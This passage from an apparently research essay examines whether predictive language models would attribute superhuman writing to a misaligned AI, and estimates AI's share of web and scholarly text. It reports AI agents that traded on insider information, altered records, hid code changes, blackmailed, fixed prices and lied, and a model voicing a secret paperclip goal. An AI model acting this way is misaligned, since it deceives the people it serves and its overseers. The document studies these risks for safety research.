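The example of *Understand* raises a difficulty for them, though. If a prompt could be the start of a story, a human novelist is a better explanation for it than a real superintelligence. A human author is also the better explanation if the predictor assigns high probability to its data ending before any superintelligence existed. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of 2023 mostly predicted text from an altered present instead of a real future, and such a model would often answer a request for superhuman research with human fiction or bluster. This protection against predicting a misaligned AI will weaken as newer training data include work by stronger AI systems.

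Garriga-Alonso has a broader reason for optimism. Writing as agarriga in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he argues that models learn what is good and bad from pre-training, and that a little further training quickly makes them favor the good. He finds it very hard to make AIs dishonest or evil by prompting alone. He cites an Apollo Research experiment in which a trading agent built on ChatGPT illegally used inside information when its colleagues put it under pressure. Instructions that strongly discouraged this brought the rate close to 0%, while instructions that strongly encouraged it brought the rate close to 100%. Garriga-Alonso thinks the agent was trying to do what its managers seemed to want.

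If he is right, the AI that a model most readily portrays is an eager subordinate, which is better than a schemer. An eager subordinate may still write a dishonest paper if the context suggests its readers want good news. The experiment also used a trained assistant, so it is weak evidence about the AI that a base model would predict as the author of a document.

### Where a model's AI characters come from

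According to Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, pre-training teaches a language model to play many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The characters come from the training data and include real and fictional people and AI systems. One of the first things the language model learns in later training is that the Assistant is an AI. It then draws on the AI characters it already knows, many of which are bad role models, such as the Terminator or HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

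Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged that goal. More likely, the model was writing as an AI character and produced a secret goal that fits the AIs in its training data. Because the opening sentence already implied a secret goal, we can learn from the example where the goal came from, but very little about how often a model would imagine a scheming AI unprompted.

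Human characters also influence how a model portrays an AI. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Research on the internal workings of models has found that features related to chatbots such as Alexa, and to computer-controlled characters in video games, are often active in ordinary conversations with an assistant. The predicted AI author of a research paper could therefore be based as much on human scientists and existing chatbots as on film villains.

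Descriptions of a character can be enough to change how a model plays it. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this. People who write about how AI behaves can therefore influence the AI that a model predicts, even if no AI wrote any of the training text.

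Models also infer character from behavior. When researchers train a model to insert security holes into code that users ask for, the model may go on to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that sabotage is evidence of a malicious character. If users in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code is only evidence of obedience, and the model does not become broadly misaligned. A prompt could plausibly have a similar effect without training. If the prompt is the opening of a paper and it hides a weakness in the paper's method, the author is more likely to be dishonest, and the predictor should expect more dishonesty in the rest.

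Models can now learn about AI from accounts of how real systems have behaved, as well as from fiction. In simulated deployments, Anthropic found AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. In the company's earlier tests, leading models had taken harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise a business's profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.

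Reports like these will enter future training data unless developers filter them out. They make misaligned AI more plausible by giving a predictor evidence from outside novels. They may also change the kind of misalignment it predicts, from a machine's plot against humanity to misconduct such as price-fixing and keeping false records. An AI that does such things could easily put a false result in a research paper. Companies have more reason to publish failures than uneventful operation, so a good predictor would need to account for that selection when estimating how typical such conduct is.

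### What happens when the training text changes

If models take their AI characters from text, then changing the text should change the characters. The worrying version is called self-fulfilling misalignment, in which people write about AIs that deceive and seize power, models learn that AIs behave this way, and the models then do the same.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the material about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading models. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of all documents. Further models learned from ordinary text plus documents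 in which AIs in high-stakes situations chose either the misaligned or the aligned action. Other language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, stories and so on.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers told each base model in the prompt that it was an AI. Synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over to new scenarios.

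All the models then went through the same assistant training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers before and after this training. The assistants were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Base model | Base model, held-back questions | Assistant | Assistant, held-back questions |
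|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Documents about well-behaved AI helped by far the most, while removing discussion of AI helped much less. The documents cut misaligned answers from 45% to 9% in the base model, worked almost as well on the held-back questions, and still made a large difference after assistant training.

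The evidence for harm from bad examples is more mixed. A model that answers at random scores 50%, so the base models, at 45% and 51%, showed little preference either way. Adding documents about misaligned AI throughout training made no difference on the held-back questions, and after assistant training this model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. When the same kind of documents came at the very end of training, the base model clearly preferred the misaligned answers, and it still did worse than the ordinary model after assistant training.

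The documents added at the end of training amounted to about a tenth of those added throughout, yet they shifted the base models more. An ideal predictor of the whole collection would have no reason to favour the documents that came last. Part of the measured effect is probably due to the ordinary tendency of recent training to affect a model more, so the percentages don't cleanly measure the models' predictions of how AIs behave.

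The study has other limits. The researchers had the budget for only one training run for each mix. In the test, the model chooses between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in a real situation, and many of the synthetic documents closely resemble the test. The assistant training focused on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and included little about deception or power-seeking by the AI itself.

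More importantly for this question, the prompts introduced an AI and asked it to choose, so none of the models had to infer an AI author from the quality of a text. Models this small are also unlikely to make a serious prediction about how a real superintelligence would behave. The experiment is therefore good evidence that text about AI shapes the weaker, more fictional personas in Hubinger's example, but it provides hardly any evidence about the superintelligent ones.

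### Making the predicted AI benign

Developers could try to make the predicted AI safer by adding examples of AIs behaving well to the training data. Marks and colleagues recommend this, and Anthropic has tried it. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic traced its models' blackmail in tests to internet text about evil AI, then wrote a dataset in which fictional AIs in similar predicaments choose differently and explain why. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the company's test for behaviour like blackmail.

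A model can score perfectly on one alignment test and still be misaligned. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes training that reduced misaligned behaviour on one test but not on other measures, and warns that this makes misalignment harder to detect. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, improved alignment more broadly, even though the documents were very unlike the test scenarios. Training on stories about AIs behaving admirably also had this broader effect.

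Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of fiction, one of which put kind AI companions into classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*. Both worked much less well than their short documents about high-stakes choices. They suspect that too much of the stories' text is plot and scenery, and that models of this size may be unable to apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision. Their method also failed to prevent the broad misalignment that can follow from training on narrow bad behaviour, and it lowered average performance on standard tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

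Hubinger also wants developers to teach models about good AI characters. He points to an earlier experiment that used synthetic documents to teach a model about a new character, an AI that flatters the system scoring its answers. The researchers then trained the model to show some of the traits the documents described, and it acquired the others without further training. A model might acquire a well-described good character in the same way.

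This is encouraging for assistants, where later training picks out the character that developers want. It is less encouraging for a plain predictor that has to infer who wrote an unsigned superhuman paper. Documents about Claude's good behaviour don't establish that other companies' AIs behave well. A capable predictor might also recognise that developers add mass-produced stories about kind AIs to the data, just as it can learn about a filter. Its guess about real superintelligences would then depend mostly on other evidence.

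The user can also write a prompt that describes a world where people build AI more safely, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest. For example, all the major laboratories might have adopted imitative amplification, in which an AI learns to imitate a person who can consult copies of that AI, or whole brain emulation, which runs a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. The predictor would still attribute superhuman work to an AI, but probably to one that is better aligned.

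The problem with this is that the user has to know which methods are safe, and someone who knows that could simply build the safe AI. Hubinger and colleagues reply that a prompt can describe things that are hard to achieve in reality, such as much closer cooperation between laboratories, more openness, and more thorough searches for a system's faults before anyone uses it.

A prompt could include news reports that a technique works, without explaining the technique in detail. The effect of these reports depends on the probability the predictor already assigned to the technique working. Suppose such reports appear 80% of the time if the technique works and 20% of the time if it fails. If the predictor had assigned a 50% chance, the reports raise it to 80%. If it had assigned a 1% chance, they raise it only to about 4%, and the most likely explanation is that the people in the reports are mistaken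 or that someone has deceived them.

Each added condition also makes the prompt less probable, which raises the odds of a hidden manipulator. Suppose the predictor attributes the text to an AI with a 30% chance of being misaligned, and describing a more careful world would cut this to 5%. If that world has a natural probability of 5% and the prior probability of a manipulator is one in a thousand, the manipulator adds about 2 percentage points, for a total risk of 7%, still far below 30%. If the more careful world has a natural probability of only one in a thousand, the total risk is 53%, which is higher than the 30% risk without the description.

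Hubinger and colleagues think there may be a lot of room for moderate improvements of this kind, but they consider the approach limited as a main strategy because no one has a really good idea for how to align powerful AI agents. They see more use for it as a backstop in prompts meant to exclude AI authors altogether. If the predictor still predicts an AI author, that AI is more likely to be one that people built carefully. The approach could also help if the predicted author is itself a predictor, since that predictor may be predicting another one, and the chain could end in an AI with goals of its own.

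## How much of the web is written by AI

The web is the largest source of training text, so the more of it AI systems write, the more often a predictor should expect an AI author. Much of this text reaches developers through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has kept an open archive of public web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. To estimate how much of the web AI wrote, researchers can sample pages from a snapshot and run a detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote a text. Detectors make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag can be well above or below the share AI wrote.

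### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it leaves unflagged. If AI wrote a share *p* of all texts, then

flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the AI text that the detector catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

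true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of pages. The true share of AI-written pages is 0.05 / 0.80, or 6.25%. Out of 10,000 pages, AI wrote 625, and the detector flags 531 of them. It also flags 469 of the 9,375 pages that people wrote, so nearly half of the flagged pages were written by people.

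When AI text is rare, small errors in the detector's specificity change the estimated share a lot. With the same 10% flagged, a specificity of 0.99 gives a true share of 10.7%, and 0.92 gives 2.6%. Overestimating the sensitivity makes the estimated share too low. If the detector catches only half of AI text, the true share is 11.1%.

Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity. Few people published AI text before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so nearly every flag on an older page is a false alarm. The detector used in Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) flagged about 1% of such pages. To measure sensitivity, researchers need texts known to be AI-written, which they usually generate themselves. The results can go out of date quickly. In 2025, the system described in He and Govindan's *DeGenTWeb* (2026) recognised nearly all of 45 websites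 made with Wix's AI site builder. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, the system recognised none of 67 new sites.

### About a quarter of web pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough estimate so far, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and counted a page as AI-generated if a language model had generated or edited its text.

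They ran one detector, Open Pangram, on every page and a second, Binoculars, on pages containing English. Open Pangram's error rates varied too much by language for a single pair of rates to be enough. Among pages from before 2022, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages but 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. It also caught only 36% of the AI texts in a test collection of other languages.

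The researchers therefore used a Bayesian model, which starts with plausible ranges for the AI share and the error rates and updates them together using the data. The model estimated specificity mostly from the 30 snapshots from before 2022, and sensitivity from labelled test collections. To check the old snapshots, the researchers ran a commercial detector on 20,100 of their pages, and it flagged only two. Their sample deliberately included extra pages from well-known sites, so they weighted the results to represent all pages with enough text.

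An estimated 23.6% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

AI text is least common on the sites that other important sites link to most. In the top group, a few hundred domains such as Wikimedia and the European Union's, the share was 11.6%. In the least linked-to group, which includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, it was 27.5%. The two least linked-to of the six groups hold about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the growth since December 2021. The share also varies with language, type of domain and length:

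| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| 150 to 299 words | 16.7% |
| 50 to 149 words | 15.2% |

Most of these differences remain among pages that are otherwise similar. For example, the gap between .com and .gov narrows from 23.6 points to 18.9.

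The 95% interval makes the overall figure look more certain than it is. When a detector flags more pages than before, either AI text or false alarms have become more common, and the data alone can't fully separate the two. The main model assumes that each detector's accuracy changed once, after 2021. Other versions that kept this assumption and let the AI share change over time gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no change in accuracy gave 27.7%, though it fitted the data much worse. In a smaller trial that let the false-alarm rate drift gradually, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%.

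The second detector, Binoculars, also supports the 24% estimate less than it seems to. It caught between 34% and 73% of the AI texts in the test collections, but in recent snapshots it flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. Either Binoculars misses most current AI text, or many of Open Pangram's flags are wrong. The first is more likely, because He and Govindan's system, which also relies on Binoculars, missed every site that they generated with several of the newest models. The estimate therefore rests mostly on Open Pangram. The rapid growth and the order of the groups seem much more certain than the exact level.

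### Why other counts differ

Other researchers' estimates range from 10% to 50%. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues, and one of the same detectors, for the Pew study. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied new websites in the Internet Archive in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They took a sample for each of 33 months up to May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Graphite, a marketing firm, studied newly published articles in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026). He and Govindan classified whole websites.

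| Study | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with enough text, August 2026, AI-generated or AI-edited | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026, AI-generated or substantially AI-edited | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025, AI-generated or AI-assisted | 35% |
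| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026, mainly AI-generated | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in early 2026, mostly AI-generated | 21% |

Much of the disagreement arises because some estimates cover only new text and others cover all existing text. Many pages on the web predate ChatGPT, so AI's share of new pages is much higher than its share of all pages. The Pew figures show this difference within a single snapshot, although only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date and those pages may not be typical.

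This also explains how AI's share of the whole web can keep rising even though its share of new articles, according to Graphite, has been flat since early 2025. If a web of 1,000 human-written pages gains 200 pages a year, half of them written by AI, AI's share of the total is 8% after one year, 14% after two and 19% after three.

In this example, growth slows, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up. One possible reason is that AI lets sites publish faster. A study by He and Govindan looked at established sites that appeared in Bing's search results and had switched to AI writing. The typical one had 2.3 times as many newly archived addresses after ChatGPT's release as before, while for other sites the number fell by about 30%. Switching also seems fairly common. Of 34,172 sites with pages from both periods, 14% had later pages that looked distinctly more machine-written than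 their earlier ones. Chance alone would produce about 1%.

He and Govindan's 21% is a share of sites. They examined 15 pages from each of 117,069 sites and flagged a site only if most of its prose appeared to be AI-generated. Combining pages makes the result more reliable, and in tests they wrongly flagged about 0.1% of human sites. They excluded sites where people write the text and AI polishes it. They flagged 2% of sites first archived in late 2022, 25% of those from early 2025 and 21% of those from early 2026. The recent fall probably isn't real, because the last figure comes from only 2,839 sites and the detector misses text from newer models. He and Govindan treat all their figures as lower bounds.

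Graphite's figure is the highest partly because it covers a narrow kind of page. The firm selected articles and list-style articles that had a publication date and at least 100 words, which are typical of what companies publish to attract visitors. It averaged the results of three commercial detectors, each of which wrongly flagged less than 2% of the articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written. The detectors missed about 1% of the AI articles that Graphite generated as a test, so correcting for both kinds of error only lowers the result from 49.9% to 49.6%. However, the test used only three models and a simple prompt, and publishers may use other models or edit the text.

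The gap between Pew's estimate and that of Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain, because both used Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages from almost the same month. For English pages, Pew's figure is 10% and Visokay and colleagues' is 32.8%. Pew included pages with very little running text, while only about 58% of the pages in the archive meet Visokay and colleagues' length requirement. If that proportion holds for English pages and the shorter ones contain no AI text, 32.8% of the eligible pages is 19% of all English pages.

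Pew also reported the flagged share without correcting it for detector errors. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.72, which Open Pangram reached on one test collection, the formula raises Pew's 10% to about 13%. Pew set a stricter threshold for flagging a page, so its sensitivity was probably lower, which would make the true share higher still. These adjustments remove most of the gap.

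### Newspapers and social media

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran a commercial detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It labeled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of 9.1%. Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, but an independent test had found a false-alarm rate of 0.08%.

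The detector flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The rate was 28% for weather reports and about 5% for articles on crime and law. It was 31% for articles in languages other than English and 8% for those in English, the reverse of the pattern on the web as a whole. Most of the non-English articles were in Spanish, and local bilingual papers may rely heavily on AI for translation. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces were by prominent guest writers, including senators and Nobel laureates.

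The web counts mostly leave out social media, because crawlers can't reach much of it and many posts are too short for a detector. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, studied 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. To avoid false alarms, they examined only comments of at least 250 tokens and flagged only those their method rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written. AI text was rare overall, although it reached 8.5% of the comments they examined in a forum for teenagers in February 2023 and 6.3% in a science forum that July. It never exceeded 1.3% in a politics forum. These figures are minimums, because such a strict rule must miss much of the AI text.

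Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, estimated the change in AI-written text rather than its level. They measured how detector scores changed between 2021–22 and 2024–25 in 26 advice communities, then subtracted the change in 90 hobby communities. The detector's error on human text cancels out if it is the same in both periods. The share of AI-written posts rose by 2–3 percentage points more in the advice communities, but there was no such difference for comments. This method can't detect a rise that affected both kinds of community equally.

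### From the share to a predictor's prior

The invented example about quality assumed that AI systems wrote 24% of all texts, which is close to Visokay and colleagues' estimate for web pages. But a prompt usually resembles a particular kind of page, and a good predictor would use the AI-written share of that kind. The table varies only this share, keeping the example's likelihood ratio of 4.6 for a prompt that requires a quality score above 3.

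| Kind of text | AI share | Prior odds | Probability of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| .edu pages | 6.1% | 0.06 | 23% |
| Most linked-to sites | 11.6% | 0.13 | 38% |
| All web pages | 23.6% | 0.31 | 59% |
| .com pages | 29.5% | 0.42 | 66% |
| New English articles | 50% | 1.00 | 82% |

A prompt that looks like a university page starts from much lower odds of an AI author than one that looks like a new commercial article, although the likelihood ratio would also differ between these kinds of text. The odds also depend on the date, and a predictor should assign almost no probability to an AI author for a page from 2019. If the AI-written share of all pages kept growing by 8.1 points a year, it would reach about 48% in August 2029, and a predictor asked for a document from that year should take this growth into account.

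AI's share of tokens, the units models train on, may also be higher than its share of pages, because AI text is more common on long pages. If long, medium and short pages average 1,000, 225 and 100 words, pages with AI text contain about 28% of all words. But if two-fifths of those pages mix human and AI writing, as in the newspaper study, and AI wrote half of each mixed page, then AI wrote about 22% of all words.

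Developers also filter what they crawl. He and Govindan used a quality filter designed for training data, and only 27% of their 50 million pages had enough English text and passed the filter. Filtering out short pages would tend to raise the AI share, while filtering out AI text would lower it. Pooling snapshots from many years also gives a lower AI share than using only the latest one.

Whether an AI generated a text or only edited it matters for whose aims shape the text. If a researcher writes a paper and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar, the paper's argument is still the researcher's. Visokay and colleagues' figure includes such cases, so it overstates how often an AI decides what a page says.

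Even when AI generates a whole page, a person has usually chosen the topic and published the page. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind about 80% of the mostly AI-written sites in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 60% of the others. Eighteen sites that share one advertising account have more than 290,000 posts on subjects such as recipes and home life. Each site credits all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

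A predictor trained on such pages would learn that AI often writes cheap commercial text. This raises the probability of an AI author in general, but is weak evidence about who would write superhuman research.

The predictor must also recognise AI text to learn these shares, because publishers rarely label it. Russell and colleagues manually checked 200 newspaper articles flagged for AI use and found that only seven disclosed it.

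## How much scholarly writing is produced with AI

The standard example of a risky prompt asks for research, so the prior odds that an AI wrote the text depend mainly on the share of research writing that AI produces.

Few scientists disclose that they used AI, and detectors make mistakes on individual papers. Most researchers who study the question therefore estimate the share of AI-assisted papers in a whole collection, without labelling individual papers. They can do this because language models use certain words unusually often, and those words become more common across a field when thousands of authors use the models. In most of these studies, a paper counts as AI-assisted if a language model wrote or edited any part of it.

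### Comparing word frequencies with the earlier trend

One way to estimate AI use is to compare how often a word appears now with how often it would have appeared if its trend from before ChatGPT had continued. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives the example of "these", which language models overuse. The word appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% expected from its 2018 to 2022 trend. If AI accounts for the difference, at least 17% of the abstracts were AI-assisted.

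The true share is probably higher, because the count misses AI-assisted abstracts that don't contain "these" and those that would have contained it anyway. In symbols, if *b* is the AI-assisted share, then

observed frequency = (1 − *b*) × human frequency + *b* × AI frequency,

and so

*b* = (observed − human) / (AI − human).

Nobody knows the AI frequency, meaning the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain "these". It can't be above 100%, so *b* is at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. If the AI frequency were only 58%, *b* would be 68%. Both figures depend on the forecast of 33%. If people would have used "these" more often than forecast even without AI, the 25% minimum could be too high.

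In *ChatGPT "contamination"*, Gray (2024) made the first estimate from marker words, concluding that language models had at least polished between 1.15% and 1.63% of articles from 2023. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) examined 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and found 454 words that were unusually common in 2024. Of these, 379 were style words, such as "delves" and "crucial". During the COVID pandemic, nearly all the unusually common words were about subject matter, such as "remdesivir", so a change of research topics is a poor explanation for the words of 2024.

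Counting abstracts that contain any word from a set gives a higher minimum estimate of AI use than counting those that contain one particular word. Kobak and colleagues got almost the same result from a set of ten common words and a separate set of 291 rare ones, and concluded that at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024 were AI-assisted. The minimum was about 20% in computational fields, 7% in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and 41% for computational papers from China.

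Holzwarth and colleagues improved the method by choosing a set of words so large that nearly every AI-assisted text should contain at least one of them. The AI frequency is then close to 100%, so the minimum is close to the true share. In simulations with a known share, the result was always within two percentage points of it. For abstracts from 2024, this version gives 31%, more than twice the earlier minimum.

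### Fitting a mixture of human and AI writing

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed another method and applied it to peer reviews, the reports in which experts judge a submitted paper. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT and had a language model write reviews under the same instructions. They then measured how often each adjective appears in human and AI sentences, and looked for the mixture of the two that best fits a new collection of reviews.

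With a single adjective, the calculation is simple. Suppose it appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences. If it appears in 2% of the new sentences, the best estimate is that 10% of them are from AI. With many adjectives, the method chooses the share *a* that maximises

Σ log((1 − *a*) × P(sentence) + *a* × Q(sentence)),

where P and Q are the probabilities of the sentence's adjectives in human and AI writing, and the sum runs over all sentences.

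Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had substantially changed or written between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. The researchers found no significant sign of AI in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals.

*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. By September 2024, the estimated share of abstract sentences modified with AI was 22.5% in computer science, 18.0% in electrical engineering, 8.9% in the *Nature* journals and 7.7% in mathematics. The method also gave 2–3% for November 2022, before ChatGPT was in use, so estimates that small are mostly error.

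These figures are shares of sentences, so 20% could mean that AI wrote a fifth of the abstracts entirely or a fifth of the sentences in every abstract. The result also depends on the AI text used for comparison. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024, with estimates of 35% and 18%.

### Papers in 2025 and 2026

The newest estimates are much higher. Holzwarth and colleagues applied their improved method to the full text of 1.19 million biomedical papers and estimated that 89% of those from December 2025 were AI-assisted. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) studied 207,111 astronomy papers and estimated 87% for the first half of 2026. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) gives lower figures, but it covers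 only abstracts and uses differences in word frequency, which tend to give underestimates.

| Share that AI wrote or edited | 2024 | 2025 | Latest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 52% | 77% | 89% (December 2025) |
| Biomedical abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% (December 2025) |
| Random 255-word passages of biomedical papers | 21% | 36% | 40% (December 2025) |
| Astronomy papers | 20% | 54% | 87% (first half of 2026) |
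| Civil and environmental engineering abstracts | 15% | 27% | – |

Saad and Ting raise a serious objection to using Holzwarth and colleagues' method on full papers. When they tried it on astronomy papers from 2025, marker words gave an estimate of 47%, but neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift" gave 51%, although there is no reason to expect language models to favour them. This happened because the typical astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 tokens in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once.

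Biomedical papers may not have grown longer in the same way, but the 89% is less certain than it looks. The figures for 255-word passages avoid this problem because their length is fixed. They are also more relevant to a predictor that learns from every passage, since one edited paragraph can make a whole paper count as AI-assisted. In December 2025, the share was 68% for passages from discussion sections and 32% for those from methods sections.

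Saad and Ting instead count marker words in proportion to a paper's length. They learn what AI-assisted astronomy papers look like from 392 papers whose authors disclosed using a language model. Their 54% estimate for 2025 assumes that the slow rise of these words before 2020 would have continued. Assuming that it would have stopped in 2020 raises the estimate to about 80%. All the other variations they tried gave at least 36%.

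The share of computer science papers with heavy AI involvement may be lower than these totals suggest. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) reports that a commercial detector flagged 43.3% of computer science review papers from 2025, which summarise earlier research, and 23.3% of the other papers. The mixture method gave 28.2% and 18.9%. Contaldi (2026) cites a study of American doctoral dissertations in science and engineering, in which the share of abstracts containing AI-generated text rose from 1.7% in 2023 to 29% in early 2026.

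### Peer reviews

AI now writes a good part of peer review too, but nobody can say precisely how much. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference:

| Detector | AI-generated | Human, refined by AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

The detectors give roughly similar estimates of how many reviews AI had some part in (more than half), but their estimates of how many AI wrote differ by a factor of five.

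The AAAI-26 conference gave each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review one official, clearly labelled AI review, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). A predictor can learn what AI reviews look like from labelled examples like these, without having to guess who wrote them.

### Why marker words fade

"Delve" became famous as a sign of ChatGPT in early 2024, and its use in papers then fell because authors had learned to delete it. Other words, such as "underscore", were still becoming more common in astronomy papers in 2026. New models also overuse different words from old ones, so a word list that worked well for detecting AI text in 2023 will gradually stop working.

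Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted astronomy papers used marker words 3.5 times as often as other papers in 2023, but only 1.5 times as often by 2026. A method that ignores this change can badly underestimate AI use. The overall frequency of marker words is 1.5 times the normal level if 20% of papers use them 3.5 times as often as normal, or if all papers use them 1.5 times as often. Someone who still assumed a factor of 3.5 would therefore report that 20% of papers were AI-assisted when the true share was 100%.

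Saad and Ting avoid this problem by remeasuring the factor in each period, using the papers that disclose AI use. But authors who disclose AI use may differ from those who use it without disclosing it. If those who disclose use marker words twice as heavily, the estimate for 2025 is too low by 22 percentage points.

People may also pick up these words from AI text and use them in their own writing. Holzwarth and colleagues think this effect is smaller and slower than direct editing by AI. That seems reasonable for 2025 but will become harder to defend as more time passes since ChatGPT's release.

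### Polished prose and AI-produced results

Suppose one scientist does an experiment, writes it up and asks a chatbot to improve the English. Another has an AI find and prove a theorem, then writes the paper without AI. Word counts will tend to detect AI use in the first paper but not the second, although AI contributed far more to the second.

Much of the AI use that the studies measure is probably polishing. Nearly all the astronomers who disclosed AI use said it was for grammar, clarity or language editing, though only 0.81% of papers from 2025 disclosed any. For 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 37% in countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% elsewhere, as one would expect if many authors want help with English.

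But there are also signs that AI does more than proofread. In his dissertation, Liang (2025) found that proofreading with ChatGPT could not fully explain the rise in AI-modified peer reviews. Invented references are another sign, since correcting grammar shouldn't add any. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that in August 2025 alone, biomedical papers in the PubMed Central archive contained 8,140 invented references, and preprints on arXiv, where scientists post papers before publication, contained 3,353. Most of the affected papers had just a few, so AI probably supplied only parts of them.

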